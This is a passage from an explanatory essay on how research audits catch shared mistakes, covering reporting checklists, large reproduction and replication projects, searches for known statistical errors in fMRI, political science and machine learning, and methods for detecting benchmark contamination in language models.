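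Writing such a justification could make an author notice a bad choice, and it gives a referee something specific to dispute. But if everyone in a field uses grades for this purpose, authors can justify the choice by citing one another.

### Past mistakes and box-ticking

The main objection to checklists is that they cover mistakes people already know about and reward authors for ticking boxes. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026), a position paper, argues that the NeurIPS checklist "verifies intention, not execution", and that someone who had fabricated results could complete REFORMS just as easily.

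Evidence supports both parts of the objection. The ARRIVE experiment and the conference checklists show that many authors complete a form without doing what it requires. As for past mistakes, Kapoor and colleagues say that REFORMS is meant to prevent "known but common errors", and they avoid taking sides in current disputes about methods. Revision can also be slow. CONSORT's main list had no separate item on missing data until 2025, 15 years after the previous version.

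The best argument for reporting checklists is that complete reporting makes later audits possible. Suppose 200 trials all fill in missing data with the patient's last recorded score, and a new checklist raises the number that report this from 80 to 160. An auditor using the checklist would report that compliance had doubled from 40% to 80%, even though all 200 trials still had the same fault. But once someone shows that the method is wrong, a second auditor can identify 160 of the affected trials instead of 80.

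COMPare depended on earlier reporting and would have been impossible without registries and protocols. When authors leave details out, later auditors cannot check them. Magnusson and colleagues found that 19.6% of the submissions without code also did not explain their evaluation metrics. If different programs calculate a metric differently, nobody can tell which version those authors used. Promises to supply the information later are a poor substitute. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study of 1,792 papers whose authors had offered to share data on request, and 93% did not share it.

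Reporting checklists have limits, because reading a full description of a study does not replace checking the work. *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026), a paper on computational social science, concludes from earlier case studies that documentation is necessary but not sufficient for reproducing results. Kapoor and colleagues describe a journal issue whose editors spent 13 months trying to reproduce the results of 12 papers with the authors' help, and succeeded with seven.

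Checklists reliably expose one kind of shared mistake, which is leaving something out. Kapoor and colleagues cite an audit of 400 AI papers in which none met all the reproducibility criteria and most met only 20–30% of them.

There is much less evidence about whether checklists expose wrong choices that authors state openly. Turner's and Hair's teams measured how completely authors reported their work, not how many bad choices a checklist had exposed. The share of such mistakes that a checklist catches is therefore unknown, and it is probably small unless an item addresses the choice itself. In the example of the 200 trials, someone would first have to discover that filling gaps with the last score gives wrong answers, perhaps by reanalysing the data with a better method.

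## Replication and reanalysis audits

In a replication or reanalysis audit, auditors redo part of the work behind many papers and count how often they get the original result. They can use this to test a choice such as filling in a patient's missing scores with the last recorded one, but they can catch a mistake only if it lies in a part of the work that they do differently.

### What each kind of audit holds fixed

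Researchers use the names of these audits loosely. *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025), from the US nonprofit Center for Open Science, distinguishes three of them. A reproduction repeats the same analysis on the same data, a robustness test applies other justifiable analyses to the same data, and a replication tests the same question with independent data. The centre admits that it once used the name "Reproducibility projects" for work in which teams collected new data.

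In a direct replication, researchers reuse the original materials and measures, while in a conceptual replication, they measure the same concept in a new way.

| Audit | What stays the same | What changes | Shared mistakes that survive, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Data, measure, analysis | The person running the analysis | Any wrong choice of data, measure or method, because the auditor repeats it |
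| Robustness test | Data, measure | The analysis | Faults in the data or measure, because every analyst starts from them; any step that all the analysts consider standard |
| Direct replication | Materials, measure, usually the analysis | The data | A bad measure or design, because it distorts the new data in the same way |
| Conceptual replication | The question, often the analysis | The data and the measure | A wrong idea of the concept, if the new measure rests on it too; customary errors of analysis |

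### A questionnaire that measures the wrong trait

Suppose researchers want to know whether people who understand finance are more likely to own shares. Their questionnaire asks how far people agree with statements such as "I understand how the stock market works", so the answers mostly measure confidence rather than knowledge. Say the score correlates at 0.9 with confidence, and confidence correlates at 0.4 with owning shares. If the score has no other connection with share ownership, the study will find a correlation of about 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and the researchers will report that knowledgeable people are more likely to own shares.

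An auditor who reruns the original code will get the same correlation, 0.36. Five analysts with the same data might change that figure by adjusting for age and income or leaving out the very rich, but the questionnaire would still be their only measure of knowledge. If other teams repeated the study with 1,000 new people each, about 95% of the teams would get a correlation between 0.31 and 0.41. The claim could easily pass all three audits.

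A conceptual replication could expose the mistake. Suppose a team replaces the questionnaire with a quiz on interest rates and inflation. If quiz scores correlate at only 0.2 with confidence and have no other link to share ownership, the team will find a correlation with share ownership of about 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The drop shows that the two tests measure different things, though someone would still have to argue that the quiz is the better test of knowledge. But if the team instead wrote a second questionnaire asking people how well they could explain inflation, and its scores correlated at 0.8 with confidence, the result would be 0.32 and the claim would seem to have passed an independent test.

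Replicators often reuse measures that nobody has properly checked. *Construct validity and the validity of replication studies* (2022) reviews the measures in the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, a set of 100 replications, and finds that the scales in the original studies commonly had little or no evidence of validity. *Measurement practices in large-scale replications* (2020) reports much the same about Many Labs 2, another large replication project, where the scales were also often short.

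New data give replicators a chance to examine a measure. The Association for Psychological Science's *Measurement Matters* describes a Reproducibility Project study in which the questionnaire items grouped differently in the replication than in the original, so the two teams may not have measured the same thing. However, the most common check tests only whether a scale's items agree with one another. In *Hidden invalidity among fifteen commonly used measures in social and personality psychology*, which draws on 144,496 experimental sessions, 89% of scales looked good when judged by that check alone. The confidence questionnaire would probably pass it too.

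### Rerunning the original analysis

SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, covered all three of the centre's categories. It involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), and its three main papers appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) looked for the data behind 600 papers published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018. They obtained the original authors' data for 146 papers (24.3%) and rebuilt the datasets for some others from their original sources. Of the 145 papers they could assess, they reproduced 52.6% precisely and 72.1% at least approximately, which meant within 15% of the original figures (or within 0.05 for p-values).

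Success depended heavily on what the authors had shared. The rate of precise reproduction was 75.0% with both data and code, 43.2% with data alone, and 11.0% when the auditors had to rebuild the dataset. Some failures may therefore reflect incomplete descriptions or the auditors' own errors, as Miske and colleagues acknowledge. If papers without data count as failures, the rate of approximate reproduction falls from 72% to 17.5%.

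Krähmer, Schächtele and Auspurg (2026), in *Code sharing and reproducibility in survey-based social research*, audited articles based on the European Social Survey, whose data are public, so unavailable data was largely not a problem. They asked for the code behind 1,123 articles and obtained it for 396, or 35%. Among the authors who replied but sent nothing, 62 had lost their code and 29 had never kept any. The team then ran the code for 100 randomly chosen articles, which contained 699 main results. Of these, 51% matched the published figure exactly, 26% differed and 23% could not be produced at all. If results from articles without code are counted as not reproducible, about 18% of all results were exactly reproducible.

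Where the size of an effect differed, the original was larger in 53 cases and smaller in 65. Chance could easily produce that split, so it is no sign that authors tended to overlook errors that strengthened their results. But this comparison cannot detect mistakes that recur every time the code is run. Krähmer and colleagues found some of those by accident, such as a study of voting behaviour that included respondents under 16, who cannot vote in any European country.

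All these articles also share a component, the survey itself, and rerunning the code would not reveal a misleading question in it.

Auditors find more when they read the code as well as run it. *Reproducibility and Robustness of Economics and Political Science Research* (Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues, 2026) covers 110 recent articles from 12 leading journals that require authors to share data and code. Some of the teams that checked the articles took part in "replication games", one-day events where three to five researchers from the same subfield test a paper they chose from a shortlist. The teams reproduced over 85% of the published claims, a higher rate than SCORE's, probably in part because of the journals' rules. Most of these journals also have an editor who checks the code before publication.

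Even so, the teams found coding errors in about 25% of the studies. Some had many duplicated observations or a mislabelled main treatment variable. Not every error affected the conclusions. Simply rerunning the code would miss such errors, because faulty code can produce the published number every time. The true share is probably higher, since only about 30% of the articles came with the raw data and the code for cleaning it.

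Some teams also rewrote the analysis in different statistical software. Of 23 such attempts, three found major differences in the results and ten found minor ones. The authors' code may explain some of these differences. Still, a bad default shared by all users of a package is unlikely to show up until someone tries another package.

### Asking many analysts

In SCORE's robustness paper, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel and colleagues (2026) took one claim from each of 100 studies and gave the original data to at least five analysts per claim. The analysts worked independently and each reported a single main result. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% led to the original conclusion, 24% showed no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% showed an effect in the opposite direction. For 34 of the 100 claims, all the analysts assigned to the claim upheld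 it, and for 80, more than half did.

If every reanalysis had the same 74% chance of agreeing with the original, all five analysts would agree with it only 22% of the time (0.74^5). They actually did so 34% of the time, which suggests that some claims hold up under almost any reasonable analysis while others depend on the analyst. Agreement on effect sizes was weaker. Only 34% of the 396 comparable estimates were within 0.05 standard deviations of the original, and 57% were within 0.20.

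Giving the same data to many analysts could expose a shared mistake if some of them analyse it differently. Aczel and colleagues cite a project in which 46 teams analysed the same speech recordings. Whether a team found evidence for the theory being tested could depend on how it turned the speech signal into a variable. Someone who read only one team's paper would not have known how much the result depended on that choice.

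Having several analysts independently reanalyze a claim works badly if they all learned the same convention. Suppose 99% of qualified analysts in a field use a faulty statistical method. The chance that all five analysts of a claim use it is 0.99^5, or 95%, so the claim may well look robust. Even with 50 analysts, the chance is about 60%. If only half the field used the method, the chance with five analysts would be 3%. Groups of this size therefore usually expose choices that researchers already disagree about, but miss those that nearly everyone makes. An auditor who already suspects the method can instead run one diagnostic test on every paper's data.

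SCORE's analysts had also seen the original studies, and Aczel's team acknowledges that this may have anchored their choices. Some analysts, though, may have wanted to find something new. All the analysts agreed with the original on 47% of claims from experiments but only 27% from observational studies. Experiments probably leave fewer decisions to the analyst, but these percentages cannot distinguish agreement due to a simple design from agreement due to common training.

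The economics and political science audit shows that analysts tend to leave the outcome variable alone. Brodeur and colleagues let the teams change whatever they thought reasonable, and 72% of significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction. Of the 2,695 reanalyses behind that figure, 973 changed the control variables and 966 changed the sample, but only 96 changed the outcome variable. Results held up worst in those 96, at 45%. All 96 were in economics, and the teams may have chosen outcomes that already looked doubtful, so the rate may not apply elsewhere. The changes were also modest, such as taking logarithms or sorting values into categories, which still rely on the original measurement.

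Experience may help analysts find problems. Six groups independently studied the results of this audit, and their clearest finding was that more experienced teams found the papers less robust. The choice of papers does not seem to explain this, since less experienced teams more often picked a paper because they doubted it. In SCORE, by contrast, analysts' expertise made no clear difference, but they had rated it themselves, mostly near the top of the scale.

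### Collecting new data

In the third SCORE paper, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues describe replications of 274 claims from 164 papers. The teams used the original materials where relevant and available, and reviewers checked the replication plans in advance. The samples were large enough that a typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. The teams found a significant effect in the original direction for 49.3% of papers. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications.

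The success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across 13 measures, because the same replication can succeed on one measure and fail on another. For example, an original study with the median sample size and correlation for its group would have 206 people and a correlation of 0.25, and a median replication would have 545 people and a correlation of 0.10. This replication is significant in the original direction, so it succeeds on the most common measure. It also succeeds on the most generous measure, which pools the two studies, because their combined correlation of about 0.14 is highly significant. But it fails on the strictest measure, because the original correlation of 0.25 is outside the replication's 95% confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.18.

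The fall in the median correlation suggests selective publication, a mistake that replications can catch. In a subsample of 200 SCORE papers, about 90% of the claims were statistically significant. Suppose the true correlation is 0.10 and a study has 206 people. A positive estimate will be significant only if it is above about 0.14, which overstates the true correlation by more than a third. If journals publish mainly significant results, many original studies will share this upward bias. The replicators registered their studies in advance and counted all the results, significant or not, so their estimates were not selected for significance.

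Selective publication may not account for the whole drop. SCORE chose only positive results, which would lead to some decline even if journals published everything. The replications may also have differed from the originals in ways that affected the results. Teams started work on only 198 of the 1,500 eligible papers, chosen partly by what was feasible.

Replicators have a good reason to keep the original measure. If they change it and the effect disappears, the original authors can say that the test was unfair. Tyner's team gives the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. A replication today could use Obama or the current president, depending on which features of the stimulus matter to the claim. But the team also warns that original and replication studies may share faulty measures, which can produce results that are replicable but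 misinterpreted.

In the audit of economics and political science, 87% of significant estimates survived when teams added new data, such as later waves of the same survey, compared with 45% when teams changed the outcome variable. The two figures come from different sets of reanalyses, so the kind of change may explain only part of the gap.

A field can do well in one of these audits and badly in another. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo et al., 2026) reports correlations of only 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23 between SCORE's measures of replication, reproduction and robustness. Education had the highest estimated replication rate of any discipline when auditors collected new data (63%), but the lowest reproduction rate when they reran the original analyses (25%). Economics had the lowest replication rate (43%) and nearly the highest reproduction rate (70%).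 These rankings are uncertain because they depend on few papers (only 13 for replication in education).

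## Searching many papers for one known mistake

Once statisticians know that a method gives wrong answers, auditors can find the papers that used it without redoing whole studies, often just by reading them. The resulting figures can be alarming, but if theory, simulation or an experiment had already shown that the method was wrong, the audit only measures how far the mistake has spread. An audit discovers a mistake if it provides the first good evidence that a practice is wrong.

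### Comparing p-values instead of effects

Suppose researchers test a painkiller on women and men and score their pain from 0 to 100. The drug lowers the women's scores by 10.9 points (p = 0.03) and the men's by 8.8 points (p = 0.08). The researchers conclude that the drug works better in women.

To support that claim, they would have to test the difference between the two effects, which is 2.1 points. If each effect has a standard error of 5, the calculation is

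standard error of the difference = √(5² + 5²) = 7.1

2.1 / 7.1 = 0.30, which gives p = 0.77

Even if the drug worked equally well in both sexes, chance would produce a gap at least this large about three times in four. The two p-values fall on opposite sides of 0.05, but the effects are nearly the same.

This mistake can produce many false claims. If the drug works equally well in both groups and each test has a 50% chance of detecting the effect, exactly one of the two tests will be significant half the time (2 × 0.5 × 0.5). *A tragedy of errors* (Allison and colleagues, 2016) also gives 50% as the mistake's maximum false-positive rate, compared with the intended 5%.

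*Estimation for Better Inference in Neuroscience* describes an influential experiment on the hormone oxytocin. The hormone had a significant effect on how much money people transferred in a game involving trust (p = 0.04, one-tailed) but not in a game involving only risk (p = 0.98). The researchers concluded that oxytocin "specifically affects trust", although they had not tested whether the two effects differed. If the effects had equal standard errors, the two-tailed p-value for the difference would be about 0.2.

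Statisticians understood the problem before anyone counted how often it occurred. In 2006, Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern published "The Difference Between 'Significant' and 'Not Significant' is not Itself Statistically Significant". Their made-up example, which *Banishing “Black/White Thinking”* recommends for teaching, has effects of 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first is clearly significant and the second is far from significant, but the difference of 15 has a standard error of 14, so it is not significant either.

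In 2011, Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers searched more than 500 neuroscience articles for the mistake. They found it in about half of the articles whose design made it possible, according to *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* (Garcia-Sifuentes and Maney, 2021).

Garcia-Sifuentes and Maney ran a similar search on 147 articles from 2019, in nine biological disciplines, that reported data by sex. In 53 of them, the authors claimed that a treatment or some other factor affected the sexes differently. They supported this claim with a significant test of the difference in only 16 (30%). In 24, they made the mistake in the painkiller example. In seven more, they compared treated males with treated females and ignored the control groups. In five, they mentioned the right test without giving its results, and in one, they claimed a difference even though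 the test had found none.

Garcia-Sifuentes and Maney did not reanalyse the data, so they point out that some of these claims may still be true. But they also found signs of bias. Of the 41 articles that took a position on whether the sexes responded differently without testing for it, 88% claimed a difference, compared with 63% of the articles that did run the test.

There is little good evidence on whether neuroscientists have improved. Garcia-Sifuentes and Maney say that the mistake is as frequent in neuroscience as it was a decade earlier, but they had only nine neuroscience articles, and only three of those included a comparison of the sexes. *Interaction effect*, a review of 645 articles from 2019 and 2020 in two leading neuroscience journals, found 221 that reported a significant interaction effect. Many neuroscientists therefore test for interactions, but the review did not count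 those who should have and didn't.

Psychologists have made little progress on a related mistake, which is to treat a nonsignificant result as evidence of no effect. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* estimates that 82% of articles discussing a nonsignificant result may have made this mistake in 2009, 85% in 2015 and 78% in 2021. These estimates are uncertain enough that the rate may not have changed.

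Correcting individual papers is slow even when the mistake is clear. Allison and colleagues spent 18 months trying to get more than 25 errors they had noticed in papers on obesity and nutrition corrected, then stopped because it took too much time. Two journals wanted to charge them about $1,700 and $2,100 to publish their letters. In another case, the journal commissioned a statistical review that confirmed the error, but the authors refused to retract the paper and the journal left it published alongside the criticisms.

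### False positives in brain scans

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. The software divides the brain into small cubes called voxels. If researchers tested 100,000 voxels at a 5% significance threshold, about 5,000 would look active by chance.

Most researchers look for clusters in brain scans. They mark every voxel that passes a first threshold, such as p = 0.01, and check whether any clump of neighbouring marked voxels is too large to be due to chance. The answer depends on how similar neighbouring voxels are, because chance produces larger clumps when their values rise and fall together. The standard software modelled this similarity as fading with distance along a bell-shaped curve, in the same way throughout the brain. In real scans, it fades more slowly and varies from place to place. The software therefore underestimated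 the size of chance clumps, and researchers mistook some of them for brain activity.

Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015), in *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, tested the three main software packages on data that should have contained no effects, so any significant result was a false positive. They analysed scans of 396 healthy people at rest as if the people had been performing a task on an invented timetable. In one version of the test, they repeatedly drew two groups at random and looked for a difference between them.

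They ran nearly two million analyses. With a first threshold of 0.01, the default in the package FSL, up to 60% of analyses produced at least one false positive, when only 5% should have. A threshold of 0.001, the default in the package SPM, gave a much lower rate, though usually still above 5%. Some researchers used an informal rule, a threshold of 0.001 and a cluster of at least ten voxels. With that rule, the rate was 50–90% for all but one of the methods tested. The published version, *Cluster failure* (2016), drew on three million analyses and reached the same conclusion.

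Critics objected that a resting brain is still active. In *A defense of using resting state fMRI as null data* (2017), Eklund's team replied that people's thoughts would have to be synchronised to produce a false result for a group, and that several different timetables had given similar error rates. In *Cluster failure revisited* (2018), Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols tried more realistic timetables, including one that differed from person to person, and the false positives remained. The critics had a point about one set of scans, from Oulu in Finland, which were not truly empty because signals from large veins appeared in the same place in many people. These signals matter when researchers test one group for activity, but they cancel out when researchers compare two groups.

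Flandin and Friston, in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, call the failure at loose thresholds "well known" and consistent with the theory behind the software. Specialists may have known that the approximation failed at these thresholds, but knowing that is much less alarming than seeing an error rate of 60%, and thousands of researchers kept using them.

The paper's headline claim about the literature was wrong. It implied that the problem affected all 40,000 published fMRI studies. Nichols withdrew the number within weeks, in the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), and made a rough estimate of how many papers had used a threshold of 0.01 or looser:

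40,000 × 0.80 × 0.59 × 0.79 × 0.24 ≈ 3,600

The estimate multiplies the number of papers by the share with original data, then by the share of those that corrected for testing many voxels, the share of those that used clusters, and the share of those with a loose threshold. The journal at first refused to print a correction because it concerned interpretation and not fact, but later agreed. In 2018, Eklund and colleagues put the number at about 2,500 of 23,000 studies.

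Nichols took his multipliers from earlier surveys of published papers, which showed how many people used the method that the resting scans had shown to be faulty. The surveys also implied that about 13,000 papers had made no correction at all, which is arguably a bigger problem.

Nobody knows how many conclusions were wrong, and few researchers had shared the data needed to find out. Eklund and colleagues think that findings based on large clusters with very small p-values could survive a better analysis, but that those with p-values just under the threshold deserve great scepticism.

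*An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* (Yeung, 2018) examined 270 papers from 2017 that used clusters. It found that 53% used a threshold looser than 0.001 or did not report one, down from about 61% in a survey of papers from 2010 and 2011. The software's default setting strongly influenced the choice of threshold. About 71% of SPM users met the 0.001 standard, compared with 23% of FSL users, up only slightly from 20%.

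Yeung's conclusion that practice had not changed is too pessimistic, since only 4% of the papers reported uncorrected results, compared with 41% in a survey of papers from 2007 to 2012. But most of that improvement probably came before *Cluster failure*, because the share was already 6% in the leading journals of 2010 and 2011. Yeung also collected the papers only a year after *Cluster failure* appeared, so many researchers would have finished their analyses before reading it.

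All three software packages now support permutation tests, which avoid the faulty assumptions by repeatedly shuffling the data to see how large chance clusters get. Only six of Yeung's 270 papers used a permutation test.

Citing a paper can also help a bad practice persist. *A citation analysis of (f)MRI papers that cited Lieberman and Cunningham (2009)* examined 225 papers that cited that article, which recommended lenient thresholds. Of these papers, 152 cited it to justify their own threshold, but only 30 of those used the thresholds it recommended. None of the 30 matched both the voxel size and the smoothing that the recommendation assumed.

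### Rain and other instruments

Political scientists cannot randomly assign people to vote. To find out whether turnout changes election results, some use rain on election day as an instrumental variable, a substitute for random assignment. Suppose rain lowers turnout by 2 percentage points and raises the Republican share of the vote by 1 point. If rain affects the result only by keeping people at home, then

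effect of turnout = effect of rain on the result / effect of rain on turnout = 1 / (−2) = −0.5

Each extra point of turnout would lower the Republican vote share by half a point. But suppose gloomy weather also changes how people vote, and this accounts for 0.4 of the 1-point rise. The true effect of turnout is then 0.6 / (−2), or −0.3. With only one instrument, researchers cannot directly test in their own data whether the instrument affects the outcome in other ways, so they usually argue that no such effect is plausible.

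In *Rain, rain, go away*, Mellon looked for the missing evidence in other people's papers. If one researcher uses rain to predict turnout and another uses it to predict income, each has documented an effect of rain that the other may have assumed away. Mellon reviewed 289 studies and listed 194 potential violations of the assumption. The blog post *Piranhas in the rain* (2020) discusses an early version that listed 137.

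These are only potential violations, because a side route matters only if it leads to the outcome being studied. Rain may affect ice-cream sales without biasing a study of elections. Mellon therefore also estimated how large the side effects would have to be to overturn published results. According to a summary by PoliSciData, plausible side effects were often large enough.

Rain causes another problem because nearby places tend to have similar weather. If an outcome such as turnout also follows a regional trend, rain can appear to affect it by coincidence. *Spurious Weather Effects* (2015) reports simulations in which standard tests found nonexistent effects up to 99% of the time. Its author also checked a Norwegian study of turnout by using rain on days without an election. That rain cannot have kept anyone from voting, so the right answer is known, as it is with the resting brain scans.

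An instrument must also have a real effect on the variable it stands in for. In the turnout example, a side effect of 0.4 points shifts the estimate by 0.2. If rain lowered turnout by only 0.2 points instead of 2, the same side effect would shift the estimate by 2. Economists call an instrument with such a small effect weak. They usually measure an instrument's strength with the F-statistic, and the customary minimum is 10.

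Lal, Lockhart and colleagues (2023), in *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?*, collected 114 articles from three leading journals and reproduced a main result from 67 of them. Most of the failures to reproduce a result were due to incomplete data. Unlike SCORE's analysts, they ran the same tests on all the papers they reproduced. Of the 70 designs in those papers, eight (11%) had weak instruments by a robust version of the F-statistic, and 12 were published without any F-statistic.

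This audit gives some idea of how many conclusions would change. As published, seven of the 70 results (10%) were not significant at the 5% level. When Lal and colleagues used methods that make fewer assumptions, the share rose to between 17% (12 results) and 35%, depending on the method.

Lal and colleagues saw the strangest pattern only when they compared the papers. In 68 of the 70 designs, the instrumental variable gave a larger estimated effect than an ordinary regression, and in 24 the estimate was at least five times as large. Researchers usually use instruments because they suspect that ordinary regression exaggerates the effect, so most estimates should have shrunk. The gap also tended to be larger when the instrument was weaker, except in designs based on experiments. Lal and colleagues think the main reason is that many instruments affect the outcome through routes other than the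 treatment, and that a weak instrument magnifies the resulting error.

Selective publication probably contributed. The standard errors were typically almost four times as large as in ordinary regressions, so only very large estimates would have been significant. Lal and colleagues say they cannot tell which estimates are wrong. The economist Alberto Alesina had already noticed the pattern by 2016, when he asked a conference why such estimates were "always five times bigger".

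AI models have since reduced the work this kind of audit takes. *Reliable Panel Regression* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, to find suitable published studies, download their data and draft code for a diagnostic test. Its author then reran and checked every result. The test is for studies that compare each country or other unit with its own past. In such studies, if a variable such as the quality of a country's bureaucracy changes slowly and is hard to measure, much of its recorded change may be measurement error. The audit's main finding was that the data often could not identify the effect of interest. Because the model helped choose the sample, it may have overlooked suitable studies, and checking the results would not reveal them.

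### Checking p-values by computer

Statcheck is a program that recalculates p-values from the other numbers in a paper. Suppose an author reports a t-statistic of 1.80 with 28 degrees of freedom and p = 0.04. The two-tailed p-value for those numbers is 0.08. Statcheck's developers call this a gross inconsistency because it changes whether the result is significant. But the mismatch might be a false alarm, since a one-tailed test would give 0.04.

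Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran statcheck on articles from eight psychology journals. The sample contained 30,717 articles, according to *Multibridge*, and statcheck extracted over 250,000 p-values from just over half of them. Half of the articles with extracted results had at least one inconsistency, and one in eight had a gross inconsistency. The rates for individual p-values were much lower, at 9.7% and 1.4%, according to *Research practices and statistical reporting quality in 250 economic psychology master's theses*.

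These inconsistencies are mostly separate slips rather than a shared specification mistake. But they may not be entirely random, because gross inconsistencies were more common among results reported as significant. Researchers may check disappointing results more carefully than welcome ones, as Birge thought physicists did with the speed of light.

The program also misses a lot. It can read only results in a standard format, and in *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental philosophy* it found none it could read in 46 of 220 papers. More importantly, it checks only the arithmetic. It would not flag the claim that the painkiller worked better in women, because 0.03 and 0.08 were both calculated correctly.

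Statcheck provides the best evidence that a check can improve practice. Nuijten and colleagues found that the average rate of inconsistencies had been stable or falling before the program was available. Nuijten and Wicherts later compared two psychology journals that had started using it during peer review with two similar journals that had not. Inconsistencies fell considerably faster at the journals using statcheck. Authors there had to deal with the flags before publication, which gave them a much stronger incentive than reading about an audit of other people's work.

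### Machine-learning pitfalls

In machine learning, the best-known mistake of this kind is leakage, in which information from the test data reaches a model during training. For example, a hospital might have several X-rays of each patient and divide the images at random between training and testing. The model can then score well by recognising patients it has already seen, which will not help with new patients.

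In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023), Kapoor and Narayanan listed 294 papers in 17 fields that were affected by leakage. They drew the list from earlier reviews that had found the problem, so the total doesn't show how common leakage is in science as a whole. They also corrected the errors in several studies that predicted civil wars, and the complex models in those studies largely lost their apparent advantage over older statistical methods, which had been large.

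Computer security researchers have audited their own field twice. In 2022, Arp and colleagues checked 30 papers from leading conferences for ten pitfalls, such as unrepresentative data and misleading performance measures, and found at least three in every paper. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) checked 72 security papers from 2023 and 2024 that involved language models for nine pitfalls. Two reviewers independently read each paper and then discussed their disagreements.

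Every paper had at least one pitfall. The most common was failing to identify the exact version of the model, which affected all or part of 62 papers (86%). None of those authors mentioned the problem. When Evertz and colleagues repeated an experiment on detecting hateful posts, one version of GPT-4 caught 82% of them and another caught only 41%. A reader told only that the model was "GPT-4" could not tell which result to expect.

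Some of the other figures depend on how the reviewers counted suspected cases. They counted leakage in 47 papers, or 65%, although the text elsewhere gives 57%. In 27 of these, they had no direct evidence but marked leakage as likely, for instance because the test data had been online before the model's training ended. Without those 27, the share is 28%.

Evertz and colleagues also showed in experiments that several of the pitfalls could distort results. For example, when they put 20% of the test data into a model's training set, its score on a common accuracy measure rose by about 0.08 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. But they did not rerun the experiments in the 72 papers, so they could not say how many of the conclusions were wrong.

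Authors discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls that the reviewers found. Evertz and colleagues take this as a sign that most went unrecognised, though some authors may have known about a weakness and not mentioned it. It is too early to know whether their audit has changed anything. The 2022 audit had already warned security researchers about some of the same problems, but the two audits' lists of pitfalls and samples of papers differ too much to show a trend.

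### Discovering a mistake or measuring its spread

| Mistake | How people knew it was a mistake | What the audit contributed | Practice afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing p-values instead of effects | Theory | Spread | Little evidence either way |
| Loose cluster thresholds in fMRI | Theory, then tests on resting scans | Spread, from surveys of papers | Slight improvement after a year |
| Weather as an instrument | Theory, then links reported in the audited papers | Partly discovery | Not yet known |
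| Weak instruments | Theory and simulation | Spread, plus an estimate of how many results would change | Not yet known |
| Inconsistent p-values | Arithmetic | Spread, and the individual errors | Faster improvement where journals ran the check |
| Leakage | Theory and earlier reviews | Spread | Not yet known |
| Pitfalls in security research | Theory and earlier experiments | Spread | Not yet known |

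These audits mostly measured how widespread a mistake was, but most of the auditors set out to count a known mistake, so the cases cannot show how often other kinds of audit discover new ones. They do show where knowledge of the mistakes came from, which in the fMRI case was not a survey of published papers. Researchers could have surveyed thresholds for another decade without learning that 0.01 was unsafe, because a paper with a false positive looks like any other.

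Mellon's audit is the best counterexample. Everyone who used rain as an instrument knew it would be a problem if rain also affected the outcome through something other than the variable they were studying, but each could argue that it didn't in their own study. The evidence against them was scattered across papers on other subjects. Mellon found it by recording what each paper linked to the weather, without having to know in advance which links would cause trouble.

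Lal and colleagues also came close to a discovery when they found that nearly all the instrumental-variable estimates were suspiciously large. The pattern was visible only across many papers, like the shortage of significant baseline differences in the anaesthesia trials.

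## Contamination audits and what they can detect

Contamination is the presence of test material, or close copies of it, in a language model's training data. It can cause the model to score well on the test. Contamination usually happens by accident, because developers train on text from the web, where people post benchmark questions and solutions.

### Degrees of contamination

One GSM8K problem asks how many pages James writes in a year if he writes a three-page letter to two friends twice a week. The answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624. A model's training data might include the question alone, perhaps in a forum post. It might include the question with its answer, so that the model can recall 624. It might also include a paraphrase, in which James posts two friends three pages each every Monday and Thursday, or a problem with the same template, in which Maria bakes four loaves for three neighbours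 once a week.

Training on test questions alone can raise a model's score. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that models improve at a task after training on similar text with instructions, even without the answers. When the match to the test is looser, contamination is hard to tell from ordinary study. A pupil who practises on past papers learns some arithmetic, and few people would call that cheating. Auditors therefore have to decide in advance how closely training text must match a test item to count as contamination.

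### Four detection methods

| Method | What the auditor needs | What it misses | Causes of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for shared word sequences | The training data | Paraphrases and translations | Passages that both texts took from a common source |
| Testing the order of the items | The model's probabilities, and a test file in arbitrary order | Single copies, paraphrases, copies in another order | A file whose order is not arbitrary |
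| Cutting off an item and asking for the rest | The model's output | Items that helped the model but that it cannot recite | Endings that are easy to guess |
| Writing a fresh twin of the test | New items of equal difficulty | Contamination that helps equally with the new items | A twin that is harder than the original |

The oldest method searches the training data for every n-gram in the test, meaning every run of n consecutive words (say, 13). OpenAI did this for GPT-3 and flagged over 90% of the items in some benchmarks, according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026). But a match doesn't always mean contamination. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of SQuAD, a reading test with passages from Wikipedia. A model trained on Wikipedia has seen those passages but not necessarily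 the questions about them.

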